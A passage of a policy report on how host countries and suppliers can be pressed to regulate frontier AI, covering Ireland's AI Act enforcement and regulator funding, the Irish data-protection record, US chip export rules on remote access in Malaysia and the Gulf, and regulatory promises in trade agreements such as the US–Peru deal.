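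If the Commission wins, the Court declares that the state has broken EU law but normally imposes no fine. The state must then comply, and if it doesn't, the Commission can go back to the Court and ask for a lump sum, a daily penalty or both. The Court can fine a state in the first judgment for failing to report how it has written an EU directive into national law, but this exception doesn't cover the AI Act, which is a regulation and takes effect without being written into national law.

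This process can be slow. In 2008 the Court found that Ireland had broken EU law by allowing a wind farm at Derrybrien without a proper environmental assessment. Ireland still hadn't carried out the assessment in 2019, when the Court ordered it to pay €5 million plus €15,000 for each further day of delay. The Court can act faster through interim measures, and in 2021 it ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day in a dispute over the independence of judges. But the Commission would have to show that waiting for a judgment would cause serious and irreparable harm, which would be difficult in a dispute over a regulator's budget.

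The closest precedent comes from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which required every member state to appoint and empower a national coordinator by February 2024. In May 2025 the Commission took five states to court because Poland had not appointed a coordinator, and Czechia, Spain, Cyprus and Portugal had not given theirs the necessary powers.

That took 15 months from the missed deadline to the referral, and a fine would require a second case. At the same pace, a dispute over Article 70 would have reached the Court in November 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have sued any state over the article so far. The five platform cases concerned missing regulators or missing powers, so a state that appoints a regulator with full powers on paper but severely underfunds it faces less legal risk.

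### Ireland's AI regulators

OpenAI opened an office in Dublin in 2023 and Anthropic followed in 2024. In April 2025 Anthropic announced plans for about 100 new jobs in Europe, including in Dublin. The numbers are small compared with those of Google or Meta, which also run their European businesses from the city. But Irish governments have worked for decades to attract American technology companies, and they hope these offices will grow.

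Ireland divided enforcement of the AI Act among existing regulators. By September 2025 it had designated 15 authorities, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment (2025). They include the Central Bank, the Data Protection Commission, the media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, and the regulators for railways, medicines and workplace safety. The department reasoned that new duties should go to the bodies that already know each sector.

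This makes sense for a medical device or a credit-scoring system, but it works less well for a general assistant that answers medical, financial and legal questions in the same conversation, because several authorities may have a claim to supervise it and each would need its own AI experts.

Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas, created the AI Office of Ireland (Oifig IS na hÉireann) in the *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026*, which the president signed on July 21, 2026. The office coordinates the authorities that apply the law, encourages them to do so consistently, supports joint investigations, helps the authorities find technical and legal expertise, and keeps a register of serious incidents and banned uses of AI. It also promotes AI innovation. The Act came into force on July 31, two days before most of the remaining rules of the EU's AI Act did.

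The sectoral authorities keep the power to investigate and punish companies. According to a law firm's briefing on Mondaq, their officers can inspect premises without warning, reverse engineer products and order a company to stop a dangerous practice. A provider that withholds its documentation or training data commits an offence.

Imposing a fine takes longer. An officer sends the company a notice of suspected non-compliance and may then refer the case to an independent adjudicator. The adjudicator decides on the balance of probabilities whether the company broke the law and how much it should pay. The authority can adopt or reject this finding. The company has 28 days to appeal to the High Court. If it doesn't appeal, the authority must still ask the court to confirm the fine. The highest fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, for practices that the AI Act bans.

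These powers matter less for frontier models because the Commission supervises both the models and the products that labs build on their own models. Irish authorities mainly deal with products that other companies make. The strictest rules for those products won't apply until December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of product (law firm William Fry, *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline*, 2026), so Ireland has some time to strengthen its regulators.

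### Whether Ireland fixed the gap in its law

An earlier plan had made the AI Office both the single point of contact and a market surveillance authority, but the bill the government published in June 2026 kept only the first role. A legal briefing on Mondaq (2026) pointed out that Article 70(2) requires the single point of contact to be a market surveillance authority, so Ireland would break EU law unless it gave the Office that status too.

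Parliament passed the bill without amendment. The minister had promised to solve the problem with a separate regulation before August 2, according to another briefing on Mondaq. The government then made the *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) (Amendment) Regulations 2026*, which designate "further bodies" as market surveillance authorities. The department's summary doesn't name these bodies, but the timing fits the promise, so the Office was probably among them.

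If so, Ireland now formally complies with Article 70(2), but little changes in practice. The earlier plan called the designation a technical step and gave the Office no sector of its own to supervise. Companies will still deal mainly with the sectoral authorities.

Ireland soon had another gap to fill. On December 2, 2026, the EU banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Irish government did not approve drafting amendments to let the media regulator police this ban until November 17, according to The Journal's *Media regulator to monitor breaches by AI that generates nude images*. That left only two weeks to pass them, even though Ireland is the European base of X, whose Grok chatbot had prompted much of the public anger about such images.

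### A regulator that depends on ministers

The Irish Act describes the AI Office as independent but guarantees it no income, and two ministers control its resources. The enterprise minister may advance it whatever sum he decides each year, with the consent of the minister for public expenditure, and the Office needs both ministers' approval to hire staff.

The enterprise minister also appoints the board. He normally chooses from people recommended by the state's recruitment service, but the Act exempted the first board from that process. One of its seven members works in his department, where she led work to set up the Office, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Minister Burke approves appointment of members to Oifig IS na hÉireann Board* (2026). Her knowledge will be useful to a new body, but her appointment also brings the Office closer to the ministry.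 The minister can direct the Office to follow government AI policy, but he cannot use this power to interfere with fines or its work coordinating the authorities. Control over money and staff is therefore a more serious threat to the Office's independence than ministerial orders.

The same ministry is responsible for attracting investment. The Government of Ireland's digital business strategy, *Grow*, lists the new AI Office among the ways to make Ireland more attractive to global technology companies. The October 2026 budget gave the Office money to promote AI literacy and adoption, according to TechCentral.ie's *Digital Business Ireland welcomes budget measures to support AI adoption*. The article gives no amount and doesn't mention supervision.

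A good regulator can attract investment, because companies like clear rules and quick answers. But strict enforcement and attracting investment conflict when an investigation might persuade a company to expand elsewhere. Ireland gains the jobs and taxes, while most of the people a badly supervised product could harm live in other countries and don't vote in Irish elections. Ministers can weaken enforcement by not funding more investigators, without ordering anyone to drop a case.

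The sectoral authorities have a similar problem. The government had planned a levy on the companies they regulate, but left it out of the bill. The minister told the Irish senate that the authorities would do the new work within their existing budget arrangements. Some may find the money, but an authority that has to choose between its old duties and AI has good reason to put the old ones first.

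### The record on data protection

Ireland has already faced this situation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. When a company operates in several member states, the regulator in the country of its main European establishment leads cases involving that company. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) therefore became the lead regulator for Google, Meta, Apple, TikTok and many others.

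The GDPR requires states to give their regulators enough resources. The budget of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) rose from €1.7 million in 2013 to €16.9 million in 2020. But the DPC had asked for an extra €5.9 million for 2020 and received €1.6 million. The companies it supervised could spend more than its annual budget on a single set of legal proceedings.

Other national regulators complained that Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) was slow and lenient. Under the GDPR, the lead regulator sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If they object and the two sides cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, where all the national regulators sit, settles the dispute by a binding vote. The Board made several of the DPC's largest decisions much tougher.

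| Case | What the DPC proposed | Result after the Board's vote |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp's privacy notices, 2021 | A fine of €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Advertising on Facebook and Instagram, 2023 | Accept the companies' legal basis for using the data; fines of up to €59 million in total | Legal basis rejected; fines of €390 million |
| Facebook's data transfers to the United States, 2023 | Stop the transfers, no fine | Stop the transfers; fine of €1.2 billion |

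The transfers case began with a complaint by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems in 2013, ten years before the fine. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated in 2023 that the Board had overruled three quarters of the DPC's decisions in major EU cases. This count covers only a few cases, and the Board sees only the disputes that regulators fail to settle among themselves.

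In its defence, the DPC reasonably argues that a decision against a rich company must be thorough enough to survive an appeal, and that disagreement between regulators is a normal part of the system. It also points to the more than €4 billion in fines it had imposed by 2025, far more than any other European regulator. The companies had paid only a small part of this because they were appealing.

Some of that total is due to the Board, including most of the €1.2 billion. But the other regulators did not object to later penalties, such as the €530 million fine on TikTok in 2025. The DPC seems to have become tougher as it gained money, experience and a clearer idea of what the others expected. It is hard to know how much each contributed.

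The Commission never took Ireland to court over this record, although the European Parliament asked it to in 2021. After a complaint to the European Ombudsman, which investigates how EU bodies do their work, the Commission agreed in 2023 to collect regular reports from national regulators on large cross-border cases. If a host has a regulator but seems to use it too little, the EU will therefore probably respond by monitoring it more closely, at least for the first few years.

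### More money, outside review or central enforcement

The simplest remedy is to give the host's regulator more money. This requires no new institution, and the growth of the DPC suggests that it can help. Even a determined regulator can handle only a few cases without enough investigators. But money doesn't remove the host's interest in keeping the companies happy, and the host decides each year whether to keep paying.

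Binding review by the other states deals with that interest more directly. A host's regulator has less to gain from being lenient when it knows that the other states will read its draft decision and can overrule it. Review can also protect the regulator at home, because the regulator can tell its ministers that the other states insisted on a fine.

Review works badly when the host doesn't investigate. The other regulators can increase a fine proposed in a draft decision, but they need a draft and the evidence behind it. In January 2025 the EU's General Court rejected the DPC's challenge and confirmed that the Board can require a lead regulator to widen its investigation. This partly solves the problem, but the host's own staff still do the work and can do it slowly. The EU has since adopted deadlines for cross-border privacy cases, which will apply from 2027.

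The AI Act avoids some of this problem because it has no lead regulator for ordinary AI systems. If an Irish authority ignores a dangerous product, a French authority can still investigate it and restrict its sale in France. But the French officials may need records or staff in Dublin, and a small country may be unable to take the same steps.

The EU gave the Commission exclusive power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models. The case for central enforcement is strong. Only a few companies make the most capable models, so 27 national teams would compete for the same scarce experts and question the same few labs. The Commission also has less reason than a national government to protect one country's jobs, and a lab cannot get softer treatment by moving its European office from Dublin to another member state.

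Central enforcement still depends on someone agreeing to fund it. The Commission can fill the 38 extra enforcement posts it wants at the EU AI Office only if the EU's 2027 budget pays for them. The member states' governments and the European Parliament agree on that budget, so states that host labs help decide it, but only together with the other member states and the Parliament.

Central enforcement also removes the protection of review by other regulators. When the DPC proposed a small fine, the other regulators could overrule it. If the Commission decides not to act against a lab, national authorities can ask it to use its powers but cannot take over the case. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, so it has its own reasons to avoid a quarrel with an American lab. Central enforcement still seems the best choice for frontier models, but the EU would be safer if the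 Commission had to publish its reasons for refusing a request from a national authority or a warning from its scientific panel.

### Whether taxpayers or companies should pay

Regulators can be funded by taxes or by fees on the companies they supervise. Taxes keep the regulator independent of those companies but leave it exposed to ministers who want to save money or please investors. Fees can rise with the regulator's workload and don't compete with hospitals and schools for public money. They may also make the regulator afraid to lose its largest payer, so the law should fix the fee formula in advance and leave companies no room to negotiate. Ireland already uses industry levies to help fund its Central Bank and its media regulator, which makes the decision to drop the AI levy harder to explain on practical grounds.

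The Digital Services Act shows how an EU-wide fee can work. The Commission estimates the cost of supervising the largest online platforms and search engines (about €45 million for 2024) and divides it among them, mainly by their number of European users. No provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income in the previous year.

Meta and TikTok challenged the first fees. In September 2025 the General Court annulled the decisions imposing them because the Commission had set the method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. The Court didn't reject the idea of a fee, and it left the existing fees in place for up to a year so the Commission could correct the mistake.

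Meta also complained that loss-making companies paid nothing, however many users they had, leaving profitable companies to pay a larger share. The same cap would suit AI labs poorly, since many spend more on computing power and research than they earn. The examples below use invented companies to compare a cap based on profit with one based on turnover.

| Company | Turnover | Profit or loss | Cap at 0.05% of profit | Cap at 0.05% of turnover |
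|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large online platform | €100 billion | €30 billion profit | €15 million | €50 million |
| Profitable lab | €20 billion | €2 billion profit | €1 million | €10 million |
| Loss-making lab | €20 billion | €5 billion loss | €0 | €10 million |
| Small loss-making lab | €200 million | €100 million loss | €0 | €100,000 |

A loss-making lab with a turnover of €20 billion could have the most dangerous model on the market and still owe no fee under the current formula. Its loss might come from training that model. If the cap were based on turnover, the lab's fee could cover the 38 extra posts at the EU AI Office, which would cost about €5.7 million a year at €150,000 each.

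Turnover isn't a perfect measure either. A small lab can build a model that needs as much testing as a large lab's, and a company such as Google earns most of its money from other businesses. The EU could instead charge a basic fee for each model with systemic risk, plus a share based on turnover. Labs must already notify the Commission of these models, so it would know whom to charge.

The AI Act does not require model providers to pay an annual fee of this kind, so the EU would have to change the law to introduce one. If it did, it should set the fee for the whole EU. If each host set its own, a country that wanted to attract labs could charge less, and its regulator would again be short of money.

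## Attach conditions to the supply of chips

The United States cannot sue Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates the way the European Commission can sue Ireland, which has accepted EU law and the EU's court. But it controls the supply of advanced chips, mostly American designs, that both countries' new data centres depend on. The data centres also need newer chips every few years to stay competitive. The US government can attach conditions to this supply that bind the buyer, the buyer's customers or the country itself. Diplomats use the term conditionality for making a benefit depend on what the recipient country does. So far the American conditions deal mainly with who uses the chips, and little with how safely anyone builds models on them.

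### How American law follows a chip

The US export regulations apply to a chip's first shipment from an American port. They also apply when someone sends the chip from one foreign country to another (a re-export), or when it passes to a new user or a new use within a foreign country (an in-country transfer). Most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, and many never enter the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends the regulations to foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. According to National Law Review, such a chip stays under US law after a foreign company builds it into a server.

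A Malaysian data centre can therefore owe duties to the US government even if its owner, staff and suppliers are all Asian. If it ignores them, American officials can refuse licences for its next order or put its operator on the Entity List, which names foreign companies that exporters may not supply without special permission. They can also punish a supplier that knew about the violation. These threats work best on an operator that plans to expand, and less well on one that already has all the chips it needs or can manage with Chinese ones.

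### From approving countries to checking customers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let suppliers ship chips to individually approved data centres under one general authorisation, instead of applying for a licence each time. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that applicants might have to give detailed information about their customers and security measures. The host government also had to assure the US government that the technology would be "safe and secure", so a company's access to chips depended partly on its government's assurances.

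In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security went much further with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that sorted countries into three tiers. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 allies, including Ireland, Japan and the United Kingdom, that could receive chips without a licence. China and other countries under American arms embargoes faced a presumption of denial. Most countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and the Gulf states, were in between. The Bureau would normally approve licences for these countries until each reached a cap.

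Orders of up to 26.9 million units of total processing performance (TPP) per customer per year, or about 1,700 H100 chips, needed no licence and were exempt from the cap. Large cloud companies from the United States and allied countries could apply for a single authorisation to install chips around the world. They had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. For example, a company with a million such chips could have installed up to 70,000 in Malaysia, and up to 250,000 in all countries outside the group combined.

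The Diffusion Rule also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 operations, which is ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the aim as giving access to destinations that would accept "safety and security mitigations". The EU's AI Act also requires weights to be protected from theft, so on this point the American rule came close to a safety rule. But the control concerned where the weights went and how well the recipient guarded them, so a developer could satisfy it with a model that nobody had tested for dangerous abilities.

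Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Industry and allied governments protested, according to Morrison Foerster, and that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, leaving companies unsure which parts still applied.

Meanwhile, the Bureau of Industry and Security became more willing to license some chips for China itself. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what the maker ships to customers for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers so that unauthorised parties can't use the chips remotely. The policy shows that a government can attach detailed conditions to a chip licence, including conditions on how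 the buyer operates.

### The rule of November 2026, step by step

The Bureau's rule on remote access, which took effect on November 19, 2026, removed the Diffusion Rule's tiers, caps, weight controls and approved data centres. It focuses on who rents a data centre's computing power and which countries chips tend to be diverted from. The Johor case, in which a Singapore operator rents 2,000 H100s to a developer from Shanghai, shows how the rule works.

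A chip supplier must first find out who will use the chips. The threshold of 12 million TPP applies to customers from Macau and 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. National Law Review points out that the "knowledge" triggering the licence requirement includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't protect itself by choosing not to ask.

The operator can't stay under the threshold by dividing the work between buildings. The rule applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres, meaning sites that share resources and work as one, even if their only connection is digital. A developer from Shanghai that rents 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Jakarta has access to about 6.3 million TPP at each site. If the sites are linked, the total is about 12.7 million and the supplier needs a licence.

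The supplier must then obtain evidence of the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls its customers. According to National Law Review, the Bureau wants to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, under the rule the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use until it resolves the doubt. This gives the supplier a strong reason to press for answers, since it can lose the sale without them.

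The checks may also have to cover the customer's own customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the Bureau's explanation that the rule also covers a customer from an unlisted country that trains models for a company from a listed country, or supplies models to one. If a Singapore start-up with no Chinese owner rents 1,000 H100s and sells its finished model to a bank in Shanghai, the chip supplier may still need a licence. Many data centres don't know who buys their tenants' products, and tenants may not want to tell them.

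If an operator starts serving such customers above the threshold after delivery, the Bureau treats the change of use as an in-country transfer. The operator must then get the licence, even if another company imported the chips. Suppliers must warn buyers of this when they sell. The 90-day period for data centres that already had such customers ends on February 17, 2027.

A data centre may serve companies from listed countries without this licence if they use the computing power only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop, and the supplier reports the arrangement. This exception doesn't cover systems that generate text, images or software.

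The rule separately addresses smuggling by requiring a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, but their suppliers must send monthly reports naming the companies involved, the chips, the quantities and the destination.

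When the Bureau considers an application for one of the five countries, it assesses the buyer along with how effective the country's export controls are and how well the country cooperates with American enforcement. A careful Malaysian company may therefore have a harder time getting chips because Malaysia's customs service is weak.

The Bureau also threatens countries that tolerate evasion. It may restrict their exports to the United States, require more licences for chips, lower their standing in the US export-control system, or blacklist the companies involved. Export restrictions would hurt a country like Malaysia most, because it sells electronics and many other goods to the United States. But that threat may be too severe to be credible, because American companies that buy those goods or run data centres in Malaysia would suffer too.

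### Whether the Bureau had the power to write the rule

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Bureau control exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of goods, software and technology. When a customer in Shanghai rents time on a chip in Johor, none of these takes place, because the chip does not move. The Bureau's earlier advice therefore left rentals outside its rules. Congress has not passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would settle whether the Bureau can control rentals.

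The Bureau responds by regulating the use of the chip instead of the rental. Governments have long restricted ordinary goods when the seller knows the buyer wants them for a missile or a nuclear weapon. In the Bureau's view, renting a chip to a particular customer is a use of the chip, and a change of use counts as a transfer even if the chip stays where it is.

The argument is strongest for new sales, since the supplier still has the chips and can refuse to ship them. It is weaker for chips that were already in Johor when the rule appeared, because their owners bought them without this condition. WilmerHale notes that the rule requires a licence for existing services but doesn't identify the prohibition the licence would lift.

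The Bureau's claim about rentals since 2023 is weaker still. It rests on a control on advanced chips "for an entity" whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a listed country. The Bureau now reads those words as covering a data centre's main remote user, meaning one that uses more than half of its total computing power. If the Johor site has 3,000 H100s, the developer uses two thirds of them and the supplier may have broken the law without realising it. The same contract was lawful on this reading if the site has 5,000, because the developer then uses only 40%. The Bureau advises companies in violation to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call its statements about earlier deals contestable, which seems fair, since the Bureau let the industry work on a different understanding for three years.

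A court might not settle the matter soon. The 2018 Act exempts most of the Bureau's decisions from the usual statute on judicial review, so a company would have to argue that the Bureau had plainly exceeded its powers, or raise the point when defending itself against a penalty.

US government agencies may also disagree about the rule. The press release that accompanied it, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual statement as a sign that the agencies were divided over whether to issue the rule at all. The Bureau is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and could still change the rule.

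### Malaysia under pressure

Malaysia began tightening its own controls well before the November rule. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country. American officials were already considering restrictions on chips for Malaysia and Thailand at that time.

Export permits cover only chips that owners declare they are exporting, and smugglers won't apply for a permit. If a company imports 1,000 chips, installs 800 and secretly ships 200 to China, an inspector who visits the data centre will find 800 chips. Without an import record, the inspector has no reason to think any are missing.

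Malaysia now plans to close this gap with a disclosure law. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the country's trade minister announced in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. On December 1 he acknowledged that officials did not know who was importing the chips, even though Malaysia had by then approved 117 data-centre projects.

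The pressure probably had some effect. Malaysia introduced its permits when it faced the threat of American restrictions, and the disclosure plan would help Malaysian companies under the new licensing policy, which takes account of the country's export controls. But Malaysia also has its own reasons to want this information. Data centres use a great deal of electricity and water, and the government can't plan for either without knowing how many machines they contain.

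The results so far are modest. Almost a year and a half after the permits began, the government still lacked the most basic fact it needed to enforce them. The United States can press Malaysia to pass a law, but Malaysia must then find customs officers and inspectors who can recognise a server, read its serial numbers and trace its owner. The measures also cover only the movement and use of chips, so they give a lab that rents computing power in Malaysia no new duty to test its model.

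### Easier terms in the Gulf

The United States can also use chips as a reward, as it has in the Gulf. Since 2023 American rules have required licences for advanced chips going to the region, partly because of its ties with China. In July 2026 the Bureau gave the UAE better terms in a separate rule, "Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates" (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). According to Holland & Knight, transactions in the UAE need no licence if only certain preapproved companies take part. For other transactions, the Bureau reviews licence applications with a presumption of approval.

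Saudi Arabia has no such list, but it belongs to a group of countries for which the Bureau also presumes approval. Malaysian buyers usually needed no licence until November 2026, but they now face a stricter review than Saudi buyers.

| Destination | Is a licence needed for the chips? | How the Bureau reviews applications |
|---|---|---|
| China and other embargoed countries | Yes | Presumes denial, but considers some less powerful chips for China and Macau case by case |
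| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, unless the recipient is American or has an American ultimate parent and the supplier reports monthly | Case by case, including the country's export controls and cooperation |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, unless only preapproved companies take part | Presumes approval |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | Presumes approval |

The table shows the licences that depend on the destination. The rule on remote access also applies, so a data centre in Abu Dhabi that rents 2,000 H100s to a company from Shanghai still needs permission.

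Malaysia has to improve its controls to avoid being treated worse, while the UAE already has favourable terms that it could lose. Favourable terms may bring better cooperation, since officials and companies in the UAE gain from keeping the preapproved firms in good standing. But the value of preapproval depends on how well the companies are checked. If Washington has grown close to a host for commercial or diplomatic reasons, it may be slow to remove a company that breaks its promises.

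Under this licensing policy, how easily a buyer gets chips depends on its location and identity. A careless lab in Abu Dhabi that rents from a preapproved company can get access to chips more easily than a careful lab in Kuala Lumpur that rents from a Malaysian company.

### Objections from host countries

A host government can object that the United States is regulating companies that have no American owner and operate outside US territory. Malaysia's parliament had no vote on the rule, yet a Malaysian company may have to turn away a customer whose business is legal in Malaysia. It may also have to give a foreign supplier confidential information about who its customers are, which the supplier can pass on to the US government.

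The Americans can reasonably reply that nobody is obliged to buy American chips and that a seller may set terms. This argument is less convincing when the chips have no good substitute, and least convincing when a company bought them before the terms existed.

The rule's treatment of American companies is harder to defend. If two identical data centres in Johor had different parent companies, one American and one Malaysian, chips for the first would need monthly reports but no licence for their destination. Chips for the second would need a licence, and approval would depend partly on how the Bureau rates the Malaysian government. The US government has some reason to trust the first more, because it can already give orders to the American parent. But customers will prefer the operator that can get new chips quickly, so over time the rule could increase American companies' share of the data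 centres in the five countries and extend the US government's reach there.

Delay probably costs operators more than paperwork. A Malaysian operator that has borrowed $500 million at 8% for a new site pays about $3.3 million a month in interest while it waits for chips, and a customer that needs the capacity for a training run may go elsewhere. Smaller operators will also struggle to trace the ownership of every customer, because they can't spread the cost of a compliance department over many sites as a large cloud company can.

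Hosts could avoid American conditions by buying Chinese chips. These chips are currently less powerful than American ones, and China wants many of them for itself, so the alternative is limited. But it will improve, and each new American condition gives hosts another reason to buy Chinese chips. The United States therefore has to choose which conditions matter most.

### What the threshold catches

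The American rule and the EU's AI Act both use an amount of computing to decide when requirements apply. The two amounts measure different things, although the numbers look similar.

Newer chips than the H100 pass the American threshold in smaller numbers, according to estimates in National Law Review.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
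| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The American threshold measures how fast a group of chips can work. The EU counts the total number of operations in a model's training, which also depends on how long the chips run and how efficiently the developer uses them. If 758 H100s run for 90 days at 40% of their maximum speed of 989.5 trillion operations per second each, they perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations:

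758 × (989.5 × 10^12) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10^24

This is about a quarter of the EU's threshold, which the same chips would need nearly 13 months to reach.

The next table applies both rules to five invented developers that sell their models in the EU, again assuming 40% of maximum speed. The American column covers only the rule on remote access.

| Developer and computing | Training operations | American licence? | Above the EU threshold? |
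|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai parent, 800 H100s in Norway for 90 days | 2.5 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Shanghai parent, 700 H100s in Norway for 15 months | 1.1 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| Shanghai parent, 2,000 H100s in Johor for six months | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| Shanghai parent, 10,000 H100s in Texas for 90 days | 3.1 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| French lab, 10,000 H100s in Norway for 90 days | 3.1 × 10^25 | No | Yes |

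The rule aims to keep computing power from Chinese companies, but it doesn't cover the Texas case. National Law Review explains that a chip in an American data centre has never been exported, so the rule's wording doesn't apply to it. The US government does have other powers over companies on its own territory.

The French lab is the clearest example of the limits of chip conditions as a safety measure. The rule on remote access imposes no requirements on it, although it trains a model with more than twelve times the computation of the first developer in the table. Even a perfect system of chip licences would not reveal whether that model could help someone design a biological weapon.

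Even so, export controls can contribute to safety. A developer that can't get enough computing power can't train the most capable models, however careful it is. If the United States is right that certain governments would use such models for weapons or cyberattacks, denying them the chips prevents some harm. The customer checks also create records of who rents large amounts of computing power, which would be useful to a safety regulator that had access to them. But the controls don't address dangers from developers the United States trusts.

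### Adding safety duties to a licence

The US government could try to do both jobs with the same licence. It could require any customer that rents more than a certain amount of computing power to test its models for dangerous abilities, protect their weights and report serious incidents. The data centre would put these duties in its contracts and cut off customers that broke them.

The Bureau's own reasoning offers some support for this. It justifies the rule on remote access partly by the danger that advanced models could help develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. A model with those abilities is dangerous if any developer lets thieves copy it or releases it without safeguards. A safety condition would therefore serve the same purpose as the existing checks, and for new sales it could rest on much the same legal power over how buyers use chips.

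A licence also provides a sanction that works abroad, which most safety regulators lack. The EU may be unable to collect a fine from a developer with no assets in Europe. But if that developer rents American chips, losing its computing power would hurt it immediately, and regulators would not need to locate its assets.

The main weakness of this idea is that it would apply only to exported chips, and the largest American labs do much of their training in the United States. No general federal law requires them to test their models. Washington would therefore demand more of a lab that trains in Malaysia than of one that trains in Texas, and a lab could avoid the duty by moving its work to the United States. Host governments would have good reason to call this protectionism. The US government would be in a much stronger position if it first imposed the same duties at home.

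The data centre's operator would also be poorly placed to judge safety. It can count chips, check who owns a company and cut off a customer, but it can't tell whether a lab tested its model honestly. The Bureau's licensing officers are experts in trade, so they would need help from a body that evaluates models, such as an AI security institute. If nobody checked the tests, labs would soon learn to meet the conditions with paperwork alone.

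Adding conditions could also weaken the existing ones. The United States wants data centres to report suspicious customers, which requires their goodwill. If each licence brings a long list of duties, more operators will look for other chips or hide what they are doing. A government that can change the conditions in a trade negotiation may also give up the safety duties first, because companies that want chips will lobby against those duties and the people they protect may not know about them.

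A narrower condition would avoid some of these problems. The licence could require the data centre to ask any customer planning a training run above 10^25 operations for proof that it had notified the safety regulator in each market that requires notice. The data centre would have to suspend service if a court or regulator in one of those markets confirmed a serious breach. In the Johor case, the developer would have to show that it had notified the European Commission, but neither the Singapore operator nor the Bureau would have to assess the model itself.

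This would give European safety rules some force in Malaysia at little cost to the operator. But the US government would have to help enforce a European law, which is unlikely given President Trump's threats over EU fines. The idea has a better chance if it starts with duties that the US and EU both already want, such as protecting model weights from theft.

Europe could also consider attaching conditions, since every maker of the most advanced chips needs machines from ASML in the Netherlands. But ASML sells to chip factories, the factories make chips for companies such as Nvidia, and those companies supply the server makers that supply data centres. A Dutch safety condition would have to pass through all of these companies to reach a lab. To enforce it, the Dutch government would have to be willing to block ASML's sales to a factory in Taiwan because of what a data centre's tenant did in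 Johor.

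## Put regulatory duties into trade and technology agreements

A trade agreement needs the foreign government's consent, whereas the United States can impose a chip licence on a foreign company without it. One country offers lower tariffs or some other benefit, and in return the other promises to change its laws or institutions, such as by setting up a regulator. Governments have used trade talks this way to get a forest inspectorate in Peru, labour courts in Mexico and a stronger privacy authority in South Korea.

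Regulatory promises are easy to make and easy to weaken later, so the agreement has to be precise enough for both sides to tell whether the partner has kept them. For example, it can name the agency, its powers and the minister it reports to. The partner should have to act before the benefits begin, because afterwards the other side has less to withhold. A poor country may need money and training to comply. The agreement also has to penalize backsliding, since a government can create an agency to win a deal and then neglect it.

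### Peru's forest inspectorate

The US–Peru Trade Promotion Agreement, in force since 2009, contains both a vague duty to enforce the law and a precise one. The vague duty, in Article 18.3 of the environment chapter (International Trade Administration, *Environment*, 2023), bars either country from repeatedly failing to enforce its environmental laws in a way that affects trade. But a government has a defence if it made a "reasonable, articulable, bona fide" decision to spend its enforcement money on something else. Most finance ministries could produce such a reason, so the article does little to prevent underfunding.

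The precise duties are in an annex on illegal logging. Peru had 18 months from the start of the agreement to hire more enforcement staff, write an anti-corruption plan for forest officials, raise criminal penalties and set an export quota for bigleaf mahogany. It also had to establish OSINFOR, which supervises timber concessions and permits, as "an independent and separate agency". The annex gives no budget or number of inspectors. It requires "sufficient" staff for the office that investigates forest crime, and Peru only has to "endeavor" to pay for its mahogany plan.

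Peru created OSINFOR in 2008, before the agreement took effect, although the deadline for doing so came after that date. The US president could bring the agreement into force only after determining that Peru was ready to comply with the parts that applied from the first day, which probably encouraged Peru to start early on the rest.

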